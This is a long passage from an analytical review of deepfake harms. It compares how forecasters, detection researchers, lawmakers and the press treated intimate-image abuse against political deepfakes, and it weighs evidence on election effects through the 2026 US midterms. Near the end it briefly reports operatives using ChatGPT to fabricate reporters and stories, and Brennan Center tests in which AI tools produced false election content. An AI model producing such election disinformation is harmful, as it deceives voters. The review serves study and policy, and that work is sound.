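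In survey experiments with 5,724 Americans, people tended to doubt a scandal that reflected badly on their own party whatever the evidence, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. These voters hardly need deepfakes as an excuse to dismiss a scandal. But Schiff and colleagues found that when politicians blamed their opponents, support rose by 0.17 standard deviations even among people from the other party, so party loyalty can't be the whole explanation.

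A false denial can also help the person making it even if it convinces nobody. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a commander on trial at the International Criminal Court who sees a video of himself giving an unlawful order and says somebody cloned his voice. The judges may not believe him, but the claim can still delay the trial and force both sides into an expensive argument between experts, effects that surveys of voters can't measure.

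### Precaution toward both risks

Raza accepts the main point of the precautionary argument, that a decade without a catastrophe doesn't prove that none will come and that the elections of 2028 may look different from those of 2024. But Raza answers that precaution against a possible harm doesn't justify neglecting a present one. Defenders of the political focus have to grant this, because a calculation of expected loss doesn't justify ignoring the smaller risk. Even on the table's most favourable assumptions for them, with a 2% chance of a discredited election, intimate-image abuse makes up 80,000 of 280,000 units, more than a quarter of the total, yet it received far less than a quarter of detection researchers' effort.

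Precaution would also have justified earlier work on intimate-image abuse, which was already happening in 2018 and likely to grow as the tools got easier to use.

Political deepfakes and intimate-image abuse compete for attention only where the same people have to choose between them, as research funders do. A newspaper that trains its staff to check recordings does not take resources from the police, and the danger to elections does not excuse an officer who is reluctant to take a pupil's complaint of intimate-image abuse.

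## Did forecasters miss intimate-image abuse, or name it and pass on?

Precaution could have led to earlier work on intimate-image abuse only if forecasters knew about it. Some left it out of their forecasts. Others described it, one group with good data, but attention still went to politics. These failures need different remedies, because a group that does not foresee a harm needs more information or different members, while a group that foresees it and moves on already has the information.

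The forecasts are the best evidence of whether forecasters missed intimate-image abuse or named it and moved on. Anyone can check whether the authors named sexual abuse, how many pages they gave it and where they ranked it. It is much harder to find out what they discussed and then cut.

### Two workshops that left the abuse out

In February 2017, specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism met in Oxford to discuss how people might misuse AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) grew out of that meeting and forecasts threats over roughly the next five years. Its definition of malicious use includes harm to individuals, but it sorts threats into digital, physical and political security, and a fake nude of a private person fits none of the three well.

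They give deepfakes one paragraph, at the end of the chapter on political security. They mention face swaps in "adult videos" and treat the realism of some of them as an early sign that people will stop believing what they see. They don't mention the women in the videos, but their list of possible political attacks includes realistic videos of state leaders making inflammatory comments.

The Reddit forum appeared while Brundage and colleagues were writing, so a short paragraph is understandable. But they could have predicted where the abuse was heading from their own general argument. They wrote that when AI makes an attack easier, more people can carry it out, and attackers start going after targets that were not worth the trouble before. They also thought people would be more willing to attack if they were anonymous and felt distant from the victim. This implies that makers of fake sexual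 videos would turn from actresses to classmates and coworkers once one photo was enough. Brundage and colleagues applied the argument to spear phishing, in which a fraudster tailors a message to one recipient, but not to the kind of deepfake that people were already making.

One of their four main recommendations was to bring a wider range of experts into the discussion, including people from civil society. Someone who worked with victims of leaked intimate photos would probably have noticed the gap.

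University College London's *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020) reported a similar exercise. In February 2019, the university brought together 31 people from universities, companies and public bodies such as the police to rank crimes that AI might make possible. Fake audio and video came top. The examples of criminal use were discrediting a public figure and impersonating someone's son or daughter on a video call to get money. Neither example is sexual, although Reddit had closed the forum a year before the exercise.

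The scoring method may have worked against intimate-image abuse even if someone had proposed it. Small groups rated each crime on four scales: the harm it would do, the criminal's profit, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to stop. The organisers averaged the ratings and put all four on a common scale, with zero as the average. They then calculated

severity = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of stopping) and (harm + profit).

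A crime therefore had to be both likely to succeed and damaging to rank high. Suppose, with invented ratings, that delegates gave the fake nude of a classmate 1.5 for achievability, 1 for difficulty of stopping, 0.5 for harm and −1 for profit, because the boy who makes it earns nothing. The first two ratings add up to 2.5 and the last two to −0.5. The severity is the lower sum, −0.5, which is below average. But the instructions counted damage to a reputation as a form of profit. A delegate who followed them closely might have given 1 for profit, raising the severity to 1.5. The result depends on whether delegates see humiliating a girl as a gain for the criminal.

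The delegates mostly rated crimes that the organisers had collected beforehand from research, news and fiction. A search of the news in 2018 very likely turned up sexual deepfakes. The organisers probably knew about them but did not think of them as a separate crime, which is closer to misclassifying the harm than failing to foresee it.

### Forecasters who named it

*Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2018) covers intimate-image abuse as well as political harms. Its subtitle lists privacy before democracy and national security, and its account of the harms begins with individuals. It describes how fake sex videos could humiliate and frighten the people in them, most of them women, then turns to elections, diplomacy, journalism and public safety. It gives more space to these harms to society than to the harms to individuals.

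The two law professors also explained why the technology would spread. Governments can restrict nuclear weapons because plutonium is scarce, but the only scarce ingredient of a deepfake is knowledge, which researchers and companies have reasons to share. They expected easy tools to follow, as had happened with photo editing. Raza writes that the article illustrated its threats through public figures, but that better describes how later researchers used the article. Anyone who read it in 2018 and then worked only on forged speeches had already read about the abuse.

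Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019), in *The State of Deepfakes*, came closest to forecasting what happened. They worked for Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection. Of the 14,678 deepfake videos they found in June and July 2019, 13,254 were on sites that specialised in deepfake pornography, 802 were on mainstream pornography sites, and only 622 were not pornographic. Their count is the source of the often-repeated figure that 96% of deepfake videos were pornographic.

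The count is biased in both directions. On YouTube, the team looked at channels that mainly published deepfakes, so it would have missed a forged speech on an ordinary account. It also left out still images and anything people shared in private, where a fake nude of a classmate would have been.

The team also reported that 99% of the people in the pornographic videos worked in entertainment, a figure that may have misled readers more. The team identified people's professions by looking up their names in Wikidata, a public database of notable people and things. Few private people have an entry there, so the method, though good at telling actresses from singers, could not have shown how many victims were unknown to the public.

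Despite its own numbers, Deeptrace gave pornography three pages, politics four and cybersecurity two. The political pages contain no confirmed case of a deepfake that deceived voters. They describe:

- the video of Gabon's president and a sex tape that allegedly showed a Malaysian minister, in neither of which experts found signs of manipulation
- the slowed-down Pelosi clip and a speeded-up clip of a White House reporter, both made with ordinary editing
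- the BuzzFeed video of Obama and an art project with fakes of Mark Zuckerberg and others, whose makers did not pass them off as real.

The authors had a reason to include Gabon and Malaysia, because a false claim that a video is a deepfake can also do political damage. Still, they gave politics more space even though they found 14,056 pornographic videos and no proven political deception.

Ajder and colleagues did, however, track what happened to DeepNude after its withdrawal. The original makers had sold the business for $30,000, and two new services were already offering a supposedly better version for $1 a photo or $20 a month. Ajder and colleagues predicted that the software would keep spreading and changing "like a virus", an accurate forecast of the nudify market four years before it took off. But they did not propose what police, schools or payment companies should do about it, and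 ended with a general call to prepare for deepfakes of every kind.

In Tech Times (2019), Ajder complained that the debate over deepfakes was all about politics and fraud, and called deepfake pornography "a very real, very current phenomenon that is harming a lot of women".

From 2023 on, official forecasts usually mentioned the abuse in some form, but tended to do so in passing. An October 2023 UK government paper on the risks of generative AI up to 2025 listed child sexual abuse images among the crimes that AI was likely to make more frequent, along with scams, ransomware and voice cloning. The paper rated digital risks such as hacking as the most serious and expected political manipulation to become as serious.

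The World Economic Forum's 2024 report mentioned non-consensual deepfake pornography as a new class of crime, in the same sentence as stock market manipulation. The report's risk ranking came from a survey in which experts rated broad risks. For the two years ahead, they ranked misinformation and disinformation first in 2024 and 2025, and second in 2026, behind economic confrontation between states. This category covers false information of every kind, most of which doesn't involve deepfakes. The 2024 survey did not let respondents rate sexual abuse separately, so its ranking doesn't show how serious they thought it was.

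The International AI Safety Report 2026 differs most from the forecasts of 2018. Its section on malicious use covers scams, blackmail and intimate images before political influence. According to the report, these crimes are well documented, but systematic data on how common they are remains limited. Intimate-image abuse was already known by 2026, so including it required no foresight.

Most of these authors named synthetic intimate-image abuse. Two groups, both made up largely of people who worked on security, crime or AI, failed to treat it as a separate threat. The early authors who described it had either studied sexual privacy for years, as Citron had, or counted videos. This is a small set of forecasts, but it suggests that who takes part matters more than how sophisticated the method is.

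### What detection researchers worked on

A forecast can name a harm in one sentence, so what people spent years working on is a better sign of how seriously they took it. Raza has the most detailed figures on that work.

Raza began with 40 keyword searches of OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, which returned 13,159 records. Removing off-topic papers, duplicates, little-cited work and everything dated 2026 left 3,124. Restricting these to major venues, plus preprints with at least five citations, left 438. Of these, 49 were surveys, work on watermarks or other papers with no specific threat. The remaining 389 divided as follows:

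| Threat | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Video of public figures | 276 | 71.0% |
| Cloned or synthetic voices | 111 | 28.5% |
| Intimate images made by peers | 1 | 0.3% |
| Fakes that spread through private messages | 1 | 0.3% |
| Live calls and streams | 0 | 0% |

A program sorted the papers by searching each title and abstract for certain words, each worth one to four points, and choosing the category with the most points. An abstract might open by mentioning non-consensual pornography and then describe a face-swap detector tested on celebrity videos. If the first phrase were worth four points and the words about face swaps and celebrities five together, the paper would count as work on public figures. That may be right, since the detector was built for celebrity faces, but more than one team may have had the abuse in mind even though the program put only one paper in that category.

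Raza tried to keep the method from favouring the paper's thesis. When two categories tied, the program chose the one with fewer papers, so ties never went to public figures. It marked about 34 of the 438 papers (7.8%) as doubtful. If all of these had been wrongly put in the public-figure group, correcting the error would still leave that group with 242 of the 389 papers, or 62%. Raza gives a more cautious worst case of about half. Elsewhere the paper gives the number of papers on intimate images as two instead of one, but the difference isn't important.

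A more serious problem is that the "public figure" category also includes actors and, in practice, almost any paper that tests its detector on a standard benchmark (a shared collection of real and fake recordings). Raza assigns ten of the 13 best-known benchmarks to public figures, but the paper's own table describes only one of the ten as showing public figures and one as showing celebrities. Three show actors, who in two cases were people paid to be filmed, and the other five contain various manipulated faces.

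The figures are convincing evidence that the field studied manipulated faces, mostly in video, and neglected fake nudes. They are much weaker evidence that concern for elections was the reason, because a researcher who detects altered faces of paid actors has not obviously prioritized politicians over schoolgirls.

The standard benchmarks also fit the abuse better in 2019 than they do now. The sexual deepfakes that Deeptrace counted were mostly face swaps of famous women, so a detector trained on swapped celebrity faces was a sensible tool for finding them. It became a poor match when nudify apps arrived, because they leave the face unchanged and generate a fake body. Researchers may have started with a reasonable problem and kept working on it after the abuse had changed.

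Raza gives three explanations for why they kept going: inherited benchmarks, data that researchers cannot ethically share, and salience. Inherited benchmarks affect research through peer review. When a student tests a new detector on a standard benchmark, reviewers can compare its score with those of dozens of others and quickly see whether it is an improvement. To work on detecting fake nudes, the student would have to build a dataset, justify the test method and find something to compare the results with before anyone considered the detector.

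The second makes that even harder, and collecting sexual images of children is itself illegal. A team could instead send its detector to a platform or hotline that lawfully holds such images and receive only the scores. This requires agreements with outside organisations, and few exist.

The third cause, salience, is supposed to influence funding calls and workshop themes through the kind of publicity that the amplification view describes. The evidence for it is the weakest of the three, because Raza presents no count of funding calls and did not interview researchers. The other two causes would have produced much the same result even if newspapers had never written about forged speeches.

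The only paper on peer-made intimate images dates from 2025, but Raza set aside 658 records from 2026, and some of those may respond to the school cases or the Grok episode. If the share of work on intimate images has risen sharply since 2025, researchers were slow to study the problem but not indifferent to it.

### One count in four news reports

Several outlets reported Deeptrace's 2019 count, which makes it a small test of how the press covered deepfakes. DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise* (2019) opened with the claim that the technology was "creating real-world political crises" and gave the 96% figure in the next sentence. Fortune (2019) mentioned the targeting of women first, then scammers and plots to destabilise governments. Cox, a reporter at Vice, wrote that political uses might come in future but that for now people were using deepfakes to target and harass women.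 Tech Times reported Ajder's complaint.

So all four articles told readers about the pornography. Only DW led with politics, and its claim about political crises came from Deeptrace itself. Four articles are far too few to represent the press, and reporters covering a report on pornography will naturally mention pornography. Coverage of deepfakes in general could be quite different.

Burkell and Gosse studied that wider coverage in 2020 and found that news articles presented deepfakes as four problems: they were too easy to make and spread, they created false beliefs, they undermined politics, and they put people into sexual content without consent. The abuse was therefore a standard topic, but the coverage did not explain why women were the targets, as their finding on misogyny shows. This suggests that the press named the harm and passed on, rather than missed it.

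Their study is a close reading of how journalists described the problem. It does not track how the share of coverage changed, and it predates nudify apps, the Swift images and the school cases. A claim that the media ignored the abuse for a decade needs coverage figures that include those later years.

### Laws on sexual and political deepfakes

American states began to act on both kinds of deepfake in 2019, and Virginia's law on sexual ones took effect that July, two months before the Texas law on elections. These are the main measures from that year on, with two South Korean laws for comparison:

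| Year | Sexual deepfakes | Political deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Virginia makes sharing them a crime; California lets victims sue | Texas and California restrict deceptive fakes of candidates before elections; Congress orders intelligence reports on foreign deepfakes |
| 2020 | Georgia and New York pass laws; South Korea makes it a crime to produce them for distribution | No further US state acts |
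| 2023 | The UK makes sharing them a crime; Minnesota passes a law | Minnesota, Michigan and Washington pass laws; South Korea bans them for 90 days before an election |
| 2024 | The EU tells member states to make publishing them a crime by June 2027 | About 15 more US states pass laws |
| 2025 | The US passes the Take It Down Act; the UK makes creating them a crime | Bills in the US Congress remain proposals |
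| 2026 | The EU bans AI systems that make them | More than two dozen US states now have laws |

By the end of 2025, more than forty states had a law covering sexual deepfakes of adults, children or both. Far fewer had one covering election deepfakes. The exact numbers depend on whether small changes to old laws are counted along with new laws, but on any reasonable count, more states have laws on sexual deepfakes.

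One reason is that legislators could extend existing criminal laws on intimate pictures to fake nudes, as Virginia did, even though the security experts of 2018 had no category for them. Legislators had no similar laws to extend to forged speeches, and American courts strongly protect political speech. California passed a broader law on election deepfakes in September 2024, and a federal judge blocked most of it about two weeks later.

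Congress acted in the reverse order. It first legislated on deepfakes in a defence bill in December 2019. The bill required the intelligence agencies to report on how foreign governments might use deepfakes and to warn Congress of any aimed at American elections, and it set up a prize for detection technology. Victims of sexual deepfakes waited until 19 May 2025 for the Take It Down Act, more than seven years after Cole's first article.

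The act makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of someone without consent, whether the image is real or made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Platforms had a year to set up a way for victims to request removal, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against those that do not comply. The House passed the bill 409 to 2. The act does not cover a boy who makes a fake nude and keeps it to himself, and it places no direct duty on the company that sold him the app.

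The federal government responded very differently to two events in the same week of January 2024. After the robocall that imitated President Biden, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, took less than three weeks to declare it illegal to use AI-generated voices in such calls without the recipient's consent. It later fined the consultant behind the call $6 million. The images of Taylor Swift led to a bill within days, but not to a law that year.

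The commission already had power over robocalls under a 1991 law, and had begun looking at AI voices the previous autumn. No agency had similar power over sexual images, so the difference in response doesn't prove that officials cared more about the president than about Swift. But Congress decides which powers agencies have, and it had known about sexual deepfakes for six years.

In Europe, laws aimed specifically at sexual deepfakes have generally gone further than those aimed at political ones. The UK has separate offences for sharing and creating sexual deepfakes, but relies on older election law for false statements about candidates. The EU's 2024 directive applies when somebody makes the image accessible to the public, so it may not cover one shared only in a small group chat.

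Passing a law is also a weak measure of attention. In 2020, South Korea made it a crime to produce sexual deepfakes for distribution, more than three years before it restricted deepfakes in elections. Its legislators had foreseen the harm and acted on it, but the wave of abuse in its schools still came in 2024. If the feminist scholars are right, the neglect would appear later, in how many complaints the police investigate and how many cases reach court. Investigating thousands of teenagers' group chats takes officers and money, whereas extending an offence costs very little.

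The legal record is therefore evidence against the claim that everyone focused on politics and nobody noticed the abuse of women. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that the neglect was concentrated among people who controlled research funding, security analysis and enforcement.

### What would settle the question

A proper audit would use a much larger set of forecasts, chosen by date and type before anyone read them. Two people would separately record whether each forecast names sexual abuse, identifies private victims, predicts growth and recommends a specific measure. The recommendation matters most, since Deeptrace would meet the other three criteria. The audit would show that forecasters missed the abuse if most forecasts before 2020 did not name it, or that they recognized it and moved on if most named it without proposing a specific measure.

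The organisers of the Oxford and London workshops may still have working papers that list the threats participants suggested. A note reading "fake porn" in those papers would show that someone raised the threat and it was later dropped, which readers can't tell from its absence in the final ranking.

The most useful records, though, are probably in the archives of research funders. If reviewers turned down proposals on intimate images more often than equally good ones on political video, the low standing of the victims would become a more convincing explanation. If researchers submitted hardly any proposals on intimate images, that would point to the incentives Raza describes, especially if they said in interviews that they had given up for lack of data. If funders recorded before 2020 that they had compared the two harms and judged a stolen election worse, they did not overlook the abuse,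 and critics would have to dispute their estimates.

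## Did political deepfakes do the damage that was expected?

People who judged a stolen election to be the worse danger predicted that a fake would deceive voters and change who won, and that people would get so used to fakes that they would stop trusting genuine recordings as evidence. Enough elections have now taken place to test part of that prediction.

The first half is hard to meet, because the result has to differ from what it would have been without the fake. If a candidate wins by 10,000 votes, a fake decided the election only if it moved about 5,000 people from the loser to the winner, or kept about 10,000 of the loser's supporters at home. A large number of political deepfakes is not enough to show this. A fake that damages a candidate who wins anyway does not meet the condition either, although it is still a harm.

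### Slovakia and New Hampshire

The fake recording of Michal Šimečka is still the best candidate for a deepfake that decided a national election. It surfaced two days before Slovakia voted on 30 September 2023. In it, a voice like Šimečka's discussed with a journalist how to buy votes from the Roma minority. Polls had shown a close race, but his party, Progressive Slovakia, won 18% of the vote to 23% for Robert Fico's Smer.

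That gap was about 148,000 votes, so the recording would have had to move about 74,000 people directly from one party to the other. The earlier polls are weak evidence that it did. Two exit polls, which asked people how they had just voted, also put Progressive Slovakia narrowly ahead. Those voters had had two days to hear the recording, so it cannot explain the exit polls' error. If surveys could be that far off about votes already cast, the difference between the earlier polls and the result may be ordinary polling error too.

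But a much smaller shift could have changed the government. Fico's coalition depended on a nationalist party that cleared the 5% threshold for seats by about 0.6 points, or fewer than 20,000 votes. No good evidence shows that the recording sent voters to that party, but the margin is too small to rule out a decisive effect. A survey of the same voters before and after they heard the recording might have answered the question.

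The effect of the New Hampshire robocalls is easier to judge. In January 2024, calls using a clone of Joe Biden's voice told Democrats to skip that week's primary and save their votes for November. Investigators estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 calls. Biden won the primary by more than 50,000 votes, so the calls could not have changed the result even if each had kept one supporter at home.

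According to Michigan Public (2024), the Democratic political consultant behind the calls said he wanted to warn people about AI. New Hampshire prosecutors charged him, and a jury acquitted him in June 2025. If he was telling the truth, the best-known American political deepfake of 2024 was meant as a warning about political deepfakes, like the Obama video in 2018.

An analyst could still estimate how many people he kept from voting. New Hampshire records who votes in its primaries, so someone with the list of numbers he called could compare turnout in those households with turnout in similar households that got no call.

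### The elections of 2024

The Knight First Amendment Institute reviewed 78 election deepfakes from a database that Wired magazine kept of AI use in elections around the world that year. Of these, 39 were not deceptive. In one, a candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to read his typed messages to voters.

Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, sorted 70 deepfakes from the US presidential race by whether they looked realistic and whether they flattered or attacked their subject:

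| | Attacks the subject | Flatters the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 11.6% | 10.1% |
| Unrealistic | 34.8% | 43.5% |

Only the top left cell matches the prediction, and it contains about eight fakes. Several of the unrealistic, flattering fakes rallied support for Donald Trump using P'Nut, a squirrel famous on Instagram that animal control officers had put down. Newer AI tools were no more likely than older editing methods to produce realistic attacks.

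Both collections count items instead of views, so eight realistic attacks could matter more than sixty jokes if one of the attacks reached 20 million people. Still, other reviews support the same conclusion. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found almost no evidence that AI had affected that year's European elections, Vice reported. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, concluded that AI had not upended the US election and pointed to viral fakes that had been edited without AI.

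Simon and Altay judged in 2025 that the predicted effects had not occurred. They relied on findings like these and on older research into persuasion, and did not newly measure what voters did. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* is more cautious. It describes strong direct effects on voters' choices as unlikely but allows for weak and indirect ones, since worse debate and news coverage can also harm an election.

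Some experts had never expected a single decisive fake. Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics, told reporters in a story Michigan Public ran that he had worried more about "death by a thousand cuts". That possibility is harder to test, because many small effects could add up to a large one without causing any incident that a database would record.

### AI-made campaign ads in 2026

American campaigns started using AI in advertising on a large scale in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, published its first count in May and updated it in September. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported a third count in October.

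| Count published | Ads | Spending on them | Ads with an AI disclaimer | Ads from the Republican side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% | 70% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% | 80% |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million | 27% | 81% |

Part of the growth comes from better searching. The project finds ads through news stories, disclaimers and students who watch the ads and flag suspicious visuals, and the students had only just begun in May. But the increase was also real, because 20 of the 33 ads in the first count had appeared since the start of April (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026).

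The change in method also makes the fall in disclosure hard to interpret. The first count probably overstated how many advertisers disclosed their use of AI, because it searched for disclaimers. As students checked more ads by eye, they were bound to find more without a label. Even so, the October share is low, given that 30 states required some kind of disclaimer by then. The true share is probably lower still, since the count is most likely to miss unlabelled ads with subtle AI editing.

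The dollar figures are estimates of what sponsors paid to show the ads, and they include the full amount spent on an ad even if only one shot was made with AI. They cover any ad "generated or enhanced" with AI, so they include ads without deepfakes. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) reports that all political ad spending for the cycle had passed $7 billion by late October, so the $137 million was about 2% of the total.

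After the vote, a higher figure, $187 million, circulated. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), a short item on the journalism site Nieman Lab, credits the figure to Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, the institute that owns PolitiFact, but does not say who did the counting. It was probably the Wesleyan project, because Deck describes the total as more than 3,000 times what campaigns spent in the 2024 cycle, which fits the project's figure of under $50,000 for that cycle. An extra $50 million in the last three weeks of a campaign is also plausible.

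Deck adds that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads, but this is more likely to be their share of the spending. In mid-October they were behind 81% of the ads and 88% of the spending. To reach 90% of the ads by election day, they would have needed about 200 more, with none from anybody else.

The comparison with 2024 exaggerates the growth somewhat because the 2024 figure is too low. In July 2023 a group supporting Ron DeSantis for president ran a television ad in Iowa with a clone of Trump's voice, and few statewide television campaigns cost less than $50,000. But no plausible correction to the 2024 figure would make the increase small.

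### The fakes of James Talarico

Several of the best-known fakes targeted James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the Republican Party's campaign arm for the Senate, released an ad in which a lifelike fake of Talarico spoke to the camera for over a minute. Dale, a reporter at CNN, wrote that none of the committee's earlier fakes had shown a candidate talking so realistically for so long. The fake Talarico read out social media posts the real one had written years earlier, and at one point added "So true. So true." The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the words "AI-generated" appeared in small type in a corner.

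In June a conservative nonprofit, Citizens for Sanity, posted six more ads. Tuquero (2026) checked them against the record in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*. In one, Talarico wears a dress and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" about "changing the gender of all your offspring". In another, he unrolls a welcome mat at the border for a cheering crowd of tattooed men with guns.

Viewers could have mistaken the March ad for real footage, but the posts in it were Talarico's own. Hardly anyone would think he had filmed the song in the June ads, but a viewer might well come away believing that he wanted children to change gender, when he had said that month that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. The welcome mat came from his real remark that the border should have a mat out front "and a lock on the door", but Citizens for Sanity left out the lock. Talarico's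 opponent, the Texas attorney general Ken Paxton, had already left it out simply by cutting the quotation short.

A deepfake detector would have been little use against the June ads. It could have confirmed that AI made the pictures, but most viewers could see that for themselves, and it would have missed the lock. Texas law was not much help either, because its ban on political deepfakes applies only in the 30 days before an election.

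The six ads had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by 22 June. An impression is one appearance on one screen, so if each viewer saw the ads twice, they reached 700,000 people. If all of those people lived in Texas and one in a hundred switched from Talarico to Paxton, the margin would have changed by 14,000 votes. The margin in Texas's last close Senate race, in 2018, was about 215,000. The ads also ran on X and elsewhere, so their total reach was larger, but the campaign was a small part of a race in which spending ran to hundreds of millions. Its sponsor paid six figures, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026).

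By October, Talarico was using the fakes in his own advertising. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes an ad in which Talarico walks through a warehouse full of televisions showing the attacks on him and denies them one by one. Another of his ads carried the line "Made by humans, not AI". He won the seat in November.

### Did the ads change votes?

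Talarico's victory is poor evidence that the fakes had no effect, because he might have won by more without them. Or they might have helped him, since Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told Axios that Paxton would probably have done better to rely on Talarico's real quotes.

If Talarico's win were proof that AI ads fail, Paxton's win in the Republican primary would be proof that they work. In January Paxton released an ad in which AI showed his rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and in May he beat Cornyn in the runoff. In a Kentucky primary the same month, AI ads attacked both leading candidates, so one of their targets was going to win whether or not the ads worked. In a school board race near Columbus, Ohio, three men released fake clips of the three women they were running against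 and lost, but The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* does not suggest that they lost because of the clips.

Experiments like Dan's, in which fake scandals damaged politicians' reputations, are a better guide, although they tested different material. Participants watch a fake because a researcher asks them to, and they usually see no reply from the politician. Voters in Texas saw cartoonish fakes of a candidate they already had views about, and then saw that candidate mock the fakes.

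An AI label can affect viewers' opinion of the sponsor as well as the target. Marketplace (2024) interviewed a researcher whose experiment suggested that labels on AI-made ads can hurt the candidates who run them. Participants who saw Michigan's label, which calls an ad "manipulated", mostly assumed ordinary video editing, as did those who saw no label. They thought of AI only when a label mentioned it. If this holds outside the experiment, sponsors have a reason to leave the label off, because doing so avoids most of the penalty.

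Voters can disapprove of a deepfake ad and still absorb its message. In a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. But Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that a fake can leave an emotional impression even on people who know it is fake.

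Campaign spending on AI ads does not show that the ads worked. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* looks at the AI videos about Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star who ran for mayor of Los Angeles. Its author suspects, but admits this is speculation, that such videos mostly please influencers who already support the candidate. That can attract donors and followers from across the country, but few of them can vote in Los Angeles.

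Most experiments are also too small to detect an effect that would matter in a close race. Suppose researchers show an AI ad to one group and nothing to another, in a race that is split about evenly. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* in vote share, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / *d*²

To reliably detect a difference of one percentage point, an experiment needs about 39,000 people in each group. With 1,000 people in each group, researchers could reliably detect only a difference of six points or more. If an experiment of that size finds no effect, there could still be one large enough to decide a close Senate race. Researchers can reduce the number of people they need by asking participants beforehand how they plan to vote. If the answers account for 80% of the variation in how participants finally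 vote, about 8,000 people per group are enough to detect a one-point difference.

The first half of the prediction has therefore failed so far, in that no known fake clearly changed a national result, though there is some doubt about Slovakia. Nobody knows whether the 2026 ads moved any votes.

There is less evidence on whether people still believe genuine recordings, because counts of ads don't measure belief. Most of the experiments on the liar's dividend predate convincing AI video. Loss of trust could also have many causes, and doubting every clip on X may be a reasonable response to what is posted there.

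### Named sponsors and anonymous forgers

Early forecasters usually expected political deepfakes to come from hidden attackers, such as foreign agencies or anonymous trolls. But the fakes that drew the most attention in 2026 came from candidates, party committees and political groups that put their names on them. When the sponsor is known, reporters can ask for an explanation and voters can hold the fake against whoever paid for it.

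The Wesleyan counts exaggerate the contrast, however. They cover paid advertising, which normally has a declared sponsor, so they would miss an anonymous forger who posted a video without paying to promote it. Even a declared sponsor's name may not reveal who paid for an ad, because nonprofits like Citizens for Sanity generally do not have to name their donors. In the Texas race, outside groups paid for 82.5% of the advertising between 8 and 27 September, while Paxton spent almost nothing, according to Wesleyan Media Project. A candidate whose advertising comes mostly from outside groups can benefit from a fake without having to defend it.

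Covert operators were also active. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that OpenAI stopped Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some outlets published the stories, which relied on plausible writing rather than fake pictures, even though tools that could make such pictures were available. In tests that Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center ran between February and August, every AI tool they tried produced convincing false election content, including a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters.

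The incentives view explains part of this. Fakes became cheaper and better, and campaigns used more of them. But both parties had access to the technology, and Republicans accounted for nearly all the spending. Tuquero cites a November 2025 study which found that campaigns were still wary of generative AI because they feared a bad reaction from the press and the public. Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Tuquero that the Trump administration's use of AI imagery had made it seem normal. Democratic strategists told Shuham that they expected voters to value authenticity more. Republican campaigns therefore seem to have become less afraid of damage to their reputations, while Democratic campaigns did not. The same fear had restrained political content makers in India.

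Anonymous political deepfakes still appeared in two European elections in October 2025. Three days before Ireland's presidential election, a video on Facebook imitated a news bulletin by the national broadcaster, RTÉ, and seemed to show the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, announcing her withdrawal. It closely matched the forecasters' scenario of a realistic, last-minute fake that could keep supporters at home. Connolly denounced it, Meta removed it, and she won with 63% of the vote.

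Her lead was too large for us to learn much about close races from the case. The lie was also unusually easy to refute, because a candidate who is still running can just say so. Šimečka had a harder task because nobody can prove that a private conversation never took place, which makes a fake recording of one the better choice for a forger.

In the Netherlands, a Facebook page posted AI-made images of the left-wing leader Frans Timmermans, including one of police officers leading him away. Reporters found that two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom were running the page, and Wilders apologised. Timmermans's and Wilders's parties both lost seats in the election that followed. Because members of a domestic party ran a page that looked like the work of anonymous trolls, the line between named campaigns and hidden forgers is less clear than the American ads suggest.

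### What would settle the question before 2028

Several American states elect governors in 2027, and campaigns and platforms could use those races to properly test whether AI ads do more damage than ordinary ones. An advertiser could randomly divide postcodes into three groups. One would get no ad, one an ordinary ad making a charge against the opponent, and one an AI version of the same charge. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the charge, and comparing the last two would show what AI adds. If the AI version reduced the opponent's vote no more than the ordinary ad did, the case for treating AI ads as a special danger would be much weaker. An additional loss of even one percentage point, however, could decide several Senate seats in a typical year.

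The campaigns with the most to gain from the results would have strong reasons to keep them private, so a university or a platform would have to hold the data. The accusations in the ads should also be true, because nobody should lie to voters for an experiment.

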